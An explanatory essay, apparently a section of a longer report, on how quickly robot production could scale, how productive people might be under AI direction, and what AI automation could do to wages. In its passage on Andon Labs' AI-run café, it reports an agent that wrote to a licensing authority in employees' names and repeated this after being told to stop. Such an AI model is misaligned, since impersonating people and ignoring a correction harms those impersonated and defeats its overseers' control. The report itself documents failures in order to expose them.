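Slightly slower growth in robot production adds many years to the time needed to scale up. If output multiplies by g each year, going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes ln(10,000) ÷ ln(g) years. The table also gives the time from 50,000 a year, which is closer to output in 2026.

| Growth in yearly output | Years from 10,000 to 100 million | Years from 50,000 to 100 million |
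|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| Doubles | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| Triples | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Grows fivefold | 5.7 | 4.7 |

The first row roughly matches the pace Smart Analytics Global expects, from 60,000 humanoids in 2026 to half a million in 2030. If growth continued at that rate, output would reach 100 million a year around 2040. Todd notes that there were many years in which Tesla more than doubled its car production. Humanoid output roughly tripled in 2026, but from a very small base and mostly for customers who did not need the robots to do useful work.

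Fivefold annual growth would be faster than any of the wartime examples Epoch AI collected. In the Second World War, American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year, synthetic rubber slightly faster, and fighter aircraft 2.8-fold. Robot production would also have to grow fivefold a year for almost five years. AI might make this possible by managing construction and designing simpler parts. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could expand production two to ten times faster than any industry has before. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. That would be a 20,000-fold increase from 50,000 in about a year, yet Epoch AI allows six to nine months just to build one factory in China.

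Epoch AI's own scenario leaves out help from AI. It assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027 and that human engineers and managers run the expansion. By the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible. At the higher range, doubling output again over the fourth year would bring the total to roughly 10 to 25 million robots. Binder's model, which counts robots of every kind, passes 20 million at about the same point. His four-year timeline is therefore within reach even without help from AI, provided that robots worth buying exist when demand surges.

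The number of robots at work also depends on how long each one lasts. At a steady output of 100 million a year, robots that lasted three years would build up to a workforce of 300 million. If they wore out after 2,000 hours of non-stop work, or 12 weeks, the same factories could keep only 23 million in service. Making up the difference would take almost four doublings of output, so longer-lasting parts, such as a better elbow motor, could do more to end the robot lag than several years of factory building.

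People would have to do much of this building. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 construction workers to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Most of the jobs require no advanced skills, and Epoch AI thinks the staff could train while the plants were being built. The figures exclude the miners, gear makers and electricians further up the supply chain, whose work AI systems would also depend on until the new robots could do it.

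## How much people could produce under AI direction

Until robots are plentiful, AI systems will depend on human workers for anything they need built or repaired, so their physical output will depend on how much people can do when an AI system chooses the steps. Binder, Cotra and Lee all accept that AI could direct people's physical work. Estimates of the gain in output go as high as tenfold, but no experiment with physical work has come close to that.

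### What employers pay manual workers for

Carl Shulman argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that people could produce much more under AI direction. He considered what each part of the human body contributes to a job. AI can replace the brain, and wheels can do much of what legs do, so hands are probably the scarcest part. The world has billions of them, but people use them for physical work only a fraction of the time. Most people in rich countries sit in offices. Even in an advanced factory, Shulman said, workers spend much of the day looking at things and deciding what to change.

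Shulman also points to wages. He thinks employers who pay skilled workers well are paying mostly for education and experience, and only a little for physical work such as lifting and turning. An AI system could use a phone's camera, microphone and speaker to supply that experience to a worker who has none. He compared this to a software update. A better AI model can run immediately on every existing chip, and AI direction could likewise improve the existing workforce without waiting for robots to be built.

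Shulman offered two rough estimates. If hand movements are about 10% of today's work, moving people into jobs where they use their hands continuously would increase the supply of manual labour tenfold in a rich country. Average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000, so raising everyone's productivity towards the rich-country level might increase output five to ten times. He called this a naive view because it ignores the time needed to build tools for all these workers.

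The 10% figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on what fills the other 90% of the day. Some of it is thinking, which AI could take over. But workers also walk between jobs, wait for machines to finish and hold things still. The novice repairing the cooling pump, for example, had to wait for the gauge to read zero, and an expert would have waited just as long. If a worker spends a fraction m of her day moving things and a fraction w walking, waiting and holding things still, and AI direction eliminates all the rest, her output rises by a factor of 1/(m + w). With m at 0.1 and w at 0, it rises tenfold. With w at 0.3, it rises only 2.5-fold.

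The comparison of incomes has a similar weakness. A builder in a poor country earns less partly because he has fewer machines, worse roads and unreliable power, and a phone can't fix any of these. The gain should be largest where the equipment is already good but skills are scarce. A company with a modern factory in a low-wage country could hire untrained people and perhaps get close to rich-country output.

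### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar total with a different method. For each of three ways AI direction could raise physical output, they estimate the size of the increase, then multiply the three estimates.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | Differences between workers in the same firm, and the pay of US labourers |
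| Better-run organisations | 3× | Differences between firms |
| More manual workers | 2× | A guess at how many office workers would switch |
| Total | About 10× | |

The three figures multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. They describe the result as uncertain and as a one-time gain, and in the forum version of their note they expect it within a few years. A tenfold gain would still be large. It equals 3.3 doublings of output, which would take Binder's machine economy more than three years at its headline rate.

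The figure for better workers rests on two studies. In one, which covered mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times as much. The other study implies 1.9 times as much. About one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the mean, so a twofold gain requires AI to make the average worker slightly better than the best of 740. Raising the average worker to the level of the best in six would increase output by only 20% to 30%.

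Davidson and Hadshar answer that today's best workers may not have reached the limits of human performance, so people directed by an AI system might outperform them. This is plausible where the best workers excel at planning, because an AI system that watched every worker could spot wasted steps that nobody had noticed. It is less plausible where their advantage comes from strength or twenty years of practice. The range of US labourers' pay, from $13 to $26 an hour, is weak evidence either way, since pay also varies with the region and the danger of the job.

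The threefold gain for firms comes from three papers on how much productivity varies between firms. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations here instead of three because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but, without good robots, would take longer to improve its machines.

That adjustment is sensible, but it leaves some double counting. Well-run firms tend to hire and train better workers, so the figure for workers already includes some of the difference between firms. If the threefold gain contains all of the twofold one, the total falls from 12 to 6. Some firms also have high sales per worker because they can charge more than their rivals, an advantage that would disappear if every firm had it.

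No data support the assumption that the manual workforce would double, though it is much more cautious than Shulman's tenfold increase. New workers also need tools and somewhere to work. A machine that one person operates doesn't produce twice as much when a second person joins them. Economists often assume that if buildings and equipment stay the same, output rises with roughly the two-thirds power of labour. Doubling the workforce then increases output only 1.6-fold. If the workers are also twice as productive, the equivalent of four times the labour produces about 2.5 times the output. With the threefold gain for firms, total output rises 7.6-fold instead of 12-fold.

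Allowing for both problems gives a lower range. If the firm figure already includes the gain from better workers, 3 × 1.6 gives 4.8, and using the lowest firm figure, 1.7, gives 2.7. A three- to eightfold rise therefore seems easier to defend than a tenfold one, and even that assumes AI can bring the average firm up to the level of the top few percent. More tools would raise the limit, but workers would have to spend part of their time making them.

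The gain would also vary between industries. Smelters and chemical plants mostly run day and night already, so extra workers would add little. A factory that runs 100 hours a week could run for the other 68 as well, but this would raise output by at most 68% unless the line also ran faster. Repair has more room to grow, because it needs less equipment than steelmaking and there is usually a backlog of broken things. Manufacturers could also turn the same metal into more valuable products, such as robots instead of cars. Robot production could therefore plausibly grow tenfold within a few years, even though a tenfold increase in steel production in that time is very hard to believe.

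AI direction would shorten the robot lag by helping people build robot factories faster. But unless pay rose as fast as output, it would also lengthen the lag by making human work cheaper. A worker who earns $30 an hour and produces twice as much as before costs $15 for what she used to produce in an hour. In the earlier cost comparison, the otherwise good robot that wore out after 2,000 hours cost $16 for the same amount of work, so it would no longer be worth buying.

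### From the warehouse to the laboratory

Many warehouses already use a simple form of computer-directed labour. Through a headset or a screen, software sends a worker to a shelf and gives the number of items to take. When she confirms that she has taken them, it sends her to the next shelf. She can do the job without knowing the stock or planning a route, but she has to recognise the right box, pick it up and notice if a bottle of shampoo has broken inside it, which people find easy and robots still do badly.

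Software can direct warehouse work effectively because it only has to choose among movements that almost every adult can already make. For the same reason, better AI may add little. The software already does most of the planning, and the worker still has to walk to the shelf. Warehouses and other workplaces that run this way have already made part of the gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect, so less of it remains.

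Laboratory work is a harder test because it requires movements that most people have never practised. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which tested whether language models help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

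The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, starting with measuring small volumes of liquid, and could try each as often as they liked. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks.

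| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the group with models to succeed, and 12% of the other group. The group with models did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly, and since this was one of several comparisons, it is suggestive at most.

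People with models did get further. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step with a model than without one. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Davidson and Hadshar's twofold gain for individual workers lies within that range and well above the central estimate, although a success rate is not the same as output per hour.

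Chat records and surveys suggest some reasons for the small effect. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in another task they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because videos show what to do with one's hands. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

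The trial probably understates what AI direction could achieve. Participants had to know what to ask, and the models received only the photographs they chose to upload. An AI system with live video from a headset could interrupt someone before she made a mistake. The models are also more than a year old. But the internet group is the right comparison for estimating economic gains, because workers can already look things up.

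The evidence from smaller trials is mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence that AI helped, and a pilot with two groups of five whose results favoured the AI group but which was too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers followed a written protocol with or without ChatGPT o1. An expert offered help when they got stuck, for instance with writing another prompt. Help with prompts supplies some of the skill that the AI was meant to replace.

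AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate on desk-based biology tasks as novices without them. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The tasks and measures differ from those in the laboratory trial, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit is lost when novices have to do the physical work.

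The UK AI Security Institute is more optimistic. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts are almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult experiment with a language model as with the internet alone. Writing a plan is cognitive work, so this finding fits the earlier desk-based result. The institute also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, though some novices in Hong and colleagues' trial succeeded without one. The finding most relevant to a job like the pump repair is that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

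AI instructions can also lack practical knowledge. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested models on questions about real laboratory procedures. The models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at answering questions that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best. Lee's worry about the unwritten know-how in chip factories therefore applies to AI-directed workers as well as to robots, since novices can't get that know-how from an AI system that lacks it.

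### Shops with an AI manager

Running a firm better takes good management as well as good instructions for each worker. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has begun to test whether AI can provide that management. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff.

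The shop has two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs and whose pay it guarantees (Fortune, 2026). A lead agent makes the main decisions, while other agents handle purchasing, messages to customers and deliveries. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the agent managing stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves. Within two weeks of the shop's opening, the agent had made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders for things the shop didn't need. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

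Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini and sends the baristas instructions over Slack. Mona started with a budget of $21,000. Futurism, citing the Associated Press, reports that the agent had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending may have been ordinary opening costs, so the difference between spending and sales doesn't show how much the café loses each week.

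Many of the agent's mistakes came from not knowing the kitchen. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, the agent suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. The agent also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

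The Stockholm agent depended on the baristas for common sense about food as well as for making the coffee, whereas the AI system in the pump example supplied the knowledge and needed the worker only for the physical work. An employee in Stockholm who followed every instruction would have made things worse. Better cameras and a full inventory might have prevented some of these mistakes, but they would not have stopped the agent from writing to the alcohol licensing authority in the names of Andon Labs employees. After being told to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name.

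Despite its title, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* notes that Andon Labs does not regard the café as a commercial venture. The company set it up to expose failures before agents run businesses without supervision. The two shops show that an AI agent can recruit people and keep a small business open. They don't show that it can do so better than a human manager, since neither was compared with a similar shop run by a person, and they don't yet support a threefold gain from better management.

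### Agents that hire people for errands

An AI system that needs physical help only briefly could hire someone for a single errand. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched the website RentAHuman for this purpose in February 2026. An AI agent can search profiles by skill, place and price, or post a bounty, a public advertisement for a paid task. The site holds the payment until someone has done the work.

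RentAHuman attracted far more workers than jobs. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups, and the site now advertises over 787,000 profiles. A profile is free to create and is little evidence that its owner has ever had a job through the site. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every publicly visible bounty on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch.

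| Measure, February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, according to the platform | 539,000 |
| Visible bounties | 303 |
| Bounties marked as completed | 37 |
| Bounties marked as completed with at least one worker's place filled | 2 |

The last figure may leave out some people who were paid. Another 48 bounties were marked "assigned" or "partially filled", and some of these may have led to paid work later. A requester can also close a bounty by hand without updating the number of places filled. But a single bounty can offer hundreds of places, and the 303 together offered 12,049. Mehta and Deshkumar give two conflicting totals for the places filled, both below 3% of those offered.

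Individual attempts to earn money went no better. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page for a bounty and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A reporter worked on the site for two days and earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

A later count shows a larger market but still doesn't show payments. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, with 980 from RentAHuman, one from a rival site and none from a second rival. Requesters had cancelled 531 of them. Removing advertisements and offers of services left 779 real tasks, just under half of which required some action in the physical world.

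It is hard to tell how many of the requesters were AI agents. Only 72 of the 779 tasks, all but one of them on RentAHuman, had a label linking the requester to an agent or a bot. Such labels are unreliable. In February, 300 of the 303 bounties visible on RentAHuman had a human label, including all 99 that had arrived through software, though people can use that software too, so those 99 didn't necessarily come from agents. Three-quarters of the tasks with an agent or bot label required physical action, compared with 45% of those with a human label, as one would expect if agents hire people mainly for what software can't do. But the 72 tasks came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

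The errands are simple, such as checking whether a shop exists at a given address, holding up a sign for a photograph, or filming an ordinary hour of one's life. The median price in February was $25 per worker. These tasks require too little skill to test whether AI can make an unskilled person skilled. The site does show that finding willing people isn't the obstacle, since far more people currently want paid work from AI agents than the agents need.

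### What instruction can't supply

Instruction helps most when a worker can already make every movement in a job but doesn't know which one comes next, and less when the movement itself takes skill. The jobs in the table illustrate the difference, though nobody has measured all of them under AI direction.

| Job | What an AI system can supply | What the worker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Picking goods in a warehouse | The shelf, the quantity and the route | Ordinary walking and grasping |
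| Replacing a pump seal | The diagnosis, the order of the steps and the safety checks | A light touch, and a sense of when a bolt is about to break |
| Welding a pipe | The settings, the order of the welds and an inspection afterwards | A steady hand, which takes long practice |
| Moving a frail patient | The care plan and the safest way to lift | Strength, and a quick response if the patient starts to fall |

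One limit is that the AI system can't feel what the worker feels, so the worker has to notice that something is wrong and describe it, as the novice at the pump did with the seized bolt. Another novice who had never felt metal start to give might have kept turning until the bolt snapped. Gloves or tools with force sensors could pass on some of this information, and a wrench that measures torque would have been enough for the bolt.

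Spoken instructions are also too slow for some work. An instruction takes a second or two to say, and the worker needs as long again to understand it and act. That delay is fine for a job that can pause between steps, but not for steering a welding torch or catching a falling patient. Some robots pair a slow planning model with a fast controller. Here the fast controller is the worker's own nervous system, and better planning by the AI won't make up for a lack of training in the task.

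An AI coach could shorten the practice people need by watching every attempt, pointing out errors that a busy supervisor would miss, and choosing exercises to correct them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models gave their clearest instructions for growing cells, which was also the task in which people succeeded sooner and with fewer attempts. Output under AI direction might therefore rise modestly at first and keep rising for months as former office workers learned their new trades. Coaching would help less with strength, and some people who have spent thirty years at a desk will be unable to carry plasterboard all day, however good the advice.

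These limits also affect how easily one worker can replace another. A newcomer to a warehouse can do the job almost as well as an experienced worker within hours. A welder with a year of practice is much harder to replace, even if an AI system does much of her planning, and that would give her more bargaining power over pay. AI systems trying to build quickly would depend most on people who already had manual skills, who would be scarcer than the number of people out of work suggests.

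## What happens to wages and the division of income

While robots lag behind AI, demand for people to do physical work should raise manual workers' pay. But many office workers who lose their jobs to AI will apply for the same manual jobs. Pay will rise only if AI increases demand for manual work faster than these newcomers add to the supply of workers.

### Scarcity against crowding

Suppose an economy's output is the square root of the product of its cognitive and physical work. It has 100 workers who each supply one unit of work, and 50 do cognitive work while 50 do physical work. Output is √(50 × 50), or 50. In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is 0.5.

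Now AI takes over all the cognitive work, and all 100 people do physical work. If AI supplies A units, output is √(100A) and the wage is 0.05√A. If AI supplies only the 50 units that people used to supply, output rises to 71 but the wage falls to 0.35. The wage returns to 0.5 when AI supplies 100 units, twice what people supplied, and reaches 1.0 at 400 units.

AI has to supply twice as much cognitive work because the number of manual workers has doubled. If only 30 of the 100 workers had done physical work at first, the manual workforce would more than triple, and AI would have to supply more than three times as much cognitive work as people had. That starting point may be more realistic. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reports that about 30% of American workers have jobs that require them to use their feet or legs.

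The result also depends on how easily cognitive work can replace physical work. A video consultation can replace some clinic visits, and better scheduling can save a plumber some trips, but someone still has to repair the pipe. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1 gives the square-root formula. Below 1, the two inputs are complements, so a shortage of one is hard to make up with the other. Above 1, they are substitutes. The table recalculates the example for three elasticities, using Y = [½C^ρ + ½P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where C is cognitive work, P is physical work and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The percentages are the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers.

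| AI's cognitive work | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 0.22 (33%) | 0.35 (50%) | 0.43 (59%) |
| 100 units | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| 400 units | 1.28 (80%) | 1.00 (50%) | 0.75 (33%) |
| 10,000 units | 1.96 (99%) | 5.00 (50%) | 2.75 (9%) |

The wage recovers at 100 units in every column. Beyond that point, workers do best at first if their work is hard to replace. But at an elasticity of 0.5 the wage can never exceed 2, because 100 people can do only so much physical work, however good the planning is. Workers then receive almost all the income, but the economy has stopped growing. At an elasticity of 2 the wage keeps rising, even though nearly all the income goes to the owners of the AI.

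AI direction might also let each person get more done, but that doesn't always raise pay. If each person gets twice as much done, the wage rises by 41% in the square-root case. But at an elasticity of 0.5, with only 50 units of AI work, the wage falls from 0.22 to 0.16, because the economy already had more physical work than it could use well.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes the optimistic case, which assumes that physical work is hard to replace. Farming employed 80–90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% today, yet real income per worker has risen about 25-fold and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. Machines made corn so cheap that a pound costs 10 cents at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shop work,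 which machines do less well. By this reasoning, workers benefit more if AI is far better than people at the jobs it takes, because AI that is only slightly better would displace them without lowering prices much.

The example supports that last point, since the wage is lower with 50 units of AI work than with 400. The history of farming is less reassuring about the robot lag, because the move out of farming took two centuries and people who left the land could go into factories and later into offices. A displaced accountant would have mainly manual work to turn to, perhaps for only a few years before robots arrived. AI Frontiers also describes how English farm labourers rioted in 1830 and destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work, though areas with plenty of other jobs had few riots or none.

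### Why pay might rise and then fall

Kording, who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, built a fuller model with a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector. Both sectors use capital and labour, and workers move freely between them. The model separates automation from the addition of AI capital, which people often treat as the same change. With automation, AI takes over more kinds of cognitive task, which pushes workers towards physical jobs. Adding AI capital puts more computing power and better software into the tasks AI already does, which raises output without replacing anyone.

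In the baseline, the amounts of AI and physical capital stay fixed while automation spreads, and the elasticity between the sectors is 0.6. With the baseline values, the model's equations give a wage that rises by about a third until AI does roughly 30% of cognitive tasks, then falls to about 8% above its starting point by the time AI does them all. Kording and Marinescu roughly estimate that computers had already automated 14% of cognitive tasks by 2018. In the model, most of the rise has already happened at 14%, and full automation would leave wages about a sixth lower than they are at that point.

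However, Kording and Marinescu did not base two of the baseline values directly on data. They chose the weight of the physical sector in total output and the weight of machines within that sector to illustrate a rise in wages followed by a fall. When they increase the weight of the physical sector from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation. The baseline therefore shows that wages could rise and then fall, but it is weak evidence that they will.

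Wages do better if the amount of AI also grows. In a second set of simulations, AI takes over all cognitive tasks within five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and then level off. Based on the equations, the ceiling is between five and six times the wage at 14% automation. If AI capital doubles every 24 months, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall, unless the two sectors are substitutes. In that case, with an elasticity of 1.33, wages drop before full automation and then grow slowly without limit.

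The faster doubling seems more realistic, since Kording and Marinescu also report that the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. But their model assumes that robots never become cheap enough to replace manual workers. It also treats all workers as identical and lets them change jobs at no cost. In reality, an accountant would lose pay while retraining and might never be as good at her new job as at her old one.

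Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages could collapse and later recover. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing each requires, starting with the least. The model has no separate category for physical work, but one scenario resembles AI outpacing robotics. In it, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves people a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse within the first few years and start to grow again around year nine.

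Wage recovery depends on how fast investors build machines. At first there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so some people still do those tasks and are paid no more than a machine would cost. Once there are enough machines, everyone can concentrate on the tasks that only people can do, and pay rises above that level. It stays there as long as K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ), where K is capital, L is labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do.

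With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, workers lose the advantage when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or 91%. In one illustration with these numbers, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. Good pay in the early years would therefore give workers little assurance of good pay later.

If wages take roughly nine years to recover, the length of the robot lag matters a great deal for workers. Binder expects the build-out of robots to take about four years, so robots would arrive while wages were still low. Lee's dates leave AI dependent on human physical labor for about forty years, most of which would come after wages had recovered. The nine-year figure comes from illustrative inputs, though, and wages would recover sooner with faster investment.

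### What workers earn once machines can do the work

The wage gains in these models last only while some work remains that machines can't do. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, examines what happens when no such work is left. He divides work into bottleneck tasks, such as producing food and energy, and supplementary tasks, such as hospitality and the arts, which the economy can grow without. He assumes that with enough computing power AI can eventually do all work, including physical work through machines it controls.

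Restrepo concludes that machines will take over all bottleneck tasks, though people may keep doing some of them. Each worker then earns at most the value of the computing power it would take to replace her. Computing power keeps growing and the human population doesn't, so the labour share of income falls towards zero. But total wages never drop below their level before AGI.

For physical work, Restrepo treats computing power as a bundle that includes energy. A realistic bundle would also include motors, gears and repairs. A mechanic's pay then couldn't stay far above the price of a robot doing the same work, so the upper limit on her pay would fall as robots became plentiful.

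The claim that total wages can't fall relies on a thought experiment. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much outside it. The wage still fell to 0.35 in the square-root example, when AI supplied 50 units of cognitive work, because all 100 people stayed in manual work. If 25 of them returned to cognitive work, they and the AI would supply 75 units of it, the other 75 people would supply 75 units of physical work, and the wage would be 0.5 again. The wage stays low only if something keeps people out of cognitive work, such as companies having reorganised around AI systems that no person can keep up with.

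Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. This matters during the robot lag, when displaced workers need tools, land and materials as well as jobs. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that he compares full automation with no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could be better off under full automation than with no automation, but still worse off than they are today.

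Thompson and colleagues also point to historical evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. AI direction would do this to experienced mechanics by taking over diagnosis and planning. Experienced manual workers could therefore lose pay even if the average manual wage rose, unless their skill was mostly physical, like a welder's.

Pay could change gradually or suddenly, depending on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that wages move smoothly when the limit is computing power, because automation spreads only as the supply grows. When the limit is missing algorithms, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly, and the workers who did it lose the extra pay they earned from being scarce. The same distinction should apply to robots. An electrician's pay would decline slowly if good robot designs exist but factories need years to build them. It could drop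 within months if the robots are already in use and lack only the software for wiring.

### Bara's 92 years

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara of the ESADE business school in Barcelona changes one of Restrepo's assumptions by supposing that at least one essential physical task can never be automated. Workers then keep a fixed share of income, however much computing power there is. If physical work has a weight of one half in production, they receive half of all income.

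The fixed share follows from the type of formula Bara uses, which includes the square-root example as a special case. With 10,000 units of AI work in the earlier table, workers receive half of all income at an elasticity of substitution of 1, but 99% at 0.5 and 9% at 2. A task that only people can do guarantees them some income, but their share depends on how easily buyers can replace it with something else.

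Bara also calculates how long people would keep doing physical work if machines could do it but needed a great deal of computing. The world starts with 10²² operations a year, and this grows about 22% annually (a continuous rate of 0.2). Replacing one hour of physical work takes 10²¹ operations, and people supply a billion hours a year, so machines could do all of it once the world had 10³⁰ operations a year. Reaching that level takes ln(10⁸) ÷ 0.2, or 92 years.

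This figure depends heavily on the growth rate. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI about 2.5 times as efficient each year. If the computing power available for physical work grew that fast, the 92 years would shrink to 20.

The example also seems to have a mistake in its units. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example uses the same number per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the starting point is probably far too low. An error in the other direction partly offsets this. A billion hours is the work of only 500,000 people, far fewer than do physical work. The table shows the effect of correcting both.

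| Inputs | Years if computing grows 22% a year | Years if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| As Bara gives them | 92 | 20 |
| Computing converted from seconds to years | 6 | 1.3 |
| The same, with a billion physical workers | 44 | 10 |

None of these figures is a good forecast. With the units corrected, the example implies that the world already has over a thousand times the computing power needed to do the cognitive work of a billion people, so computing power is evidently not all that holds automation back. More importantly, the calculation measures the robot lag only in computing power. A robot with unlimited computing power would still need a hand that can seat a connector and an elbow that lasts for years. Bara's argument about income shares doesn't depend on the 92 years, but it does assume that there is some physical task robots will remain unable to do, and the example gives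 no reason to think so.

Human labor could also remain a bottleneck in office work. In reply to Restrepo, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on the cost of having people verify what AI agents do. If companies run more agents than people can check, the agents may produce work that looks valuable but does hidden damage. Many office workers might therefore stay employed as checkers, and fewer would crowd into the trades.

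### What employment figures can show so far

Under the baseline assumptions of Kording and Marinescu's model, further automation can lower wages only if it raises the share of workers in physical jobs. They treat a rise in that share as an early warning. It wouldn't prove that wages were about to fall, since AI might be raising output fast enough to compensate. But if the share is stable or falling, workers have not begun crowding into physical jobs.

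The evidence they cite shows no crowding yet. Hampole and colleagues found in early 2025 that demand for labour was falling in jobs exposed to AI, but that rising overall demand offset most of the loss. Their estimates imply that less exposed jobs, such as preparing and serving food, were becoming a smaller share of employment because companies that didn't use AI were growing more slowly. In the model, this pattern accompanies rising wages.

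Other studies from the same period found small effects. Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish administrative records and found that chatbots had no effect on employment at the companies that adopted them, and that workers who used them saved about 3% of their time. In American surveys from late 2024, Bick and colleagues found time savings of 5.4% among users and 1.4% across all workers. These figures describe chatbots that helped people with their work, so they are weak evidence about the effects of AI agents that can finish a day's work or more without help.

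More recent news points to larger job losses in some offices. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey attributed the cuts to AI tools. One announcement can't show how much of the reduction AI caused, since companies also cut jobs after hiring too many people or losing customers. It also doesn't show whether the workers found other office jobs, retrained as electricians or stopped working, which matters for the robot lag.

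Pay in the trades is an ambiguous test because higher pay for electricians could have two different causes. AI might be making their work more valuable throughout the economy, as the models predict. Or technology companies might need a lot of wiring for new data centres, which would raise electricians' pay even if AI replaced no office workers, but only until construction ended. Comparing electricians near the building sites with those far away would help to separate the two causes, as would looking at pay in manual jobs that data centres don't need, such as nursing and hairdressing.

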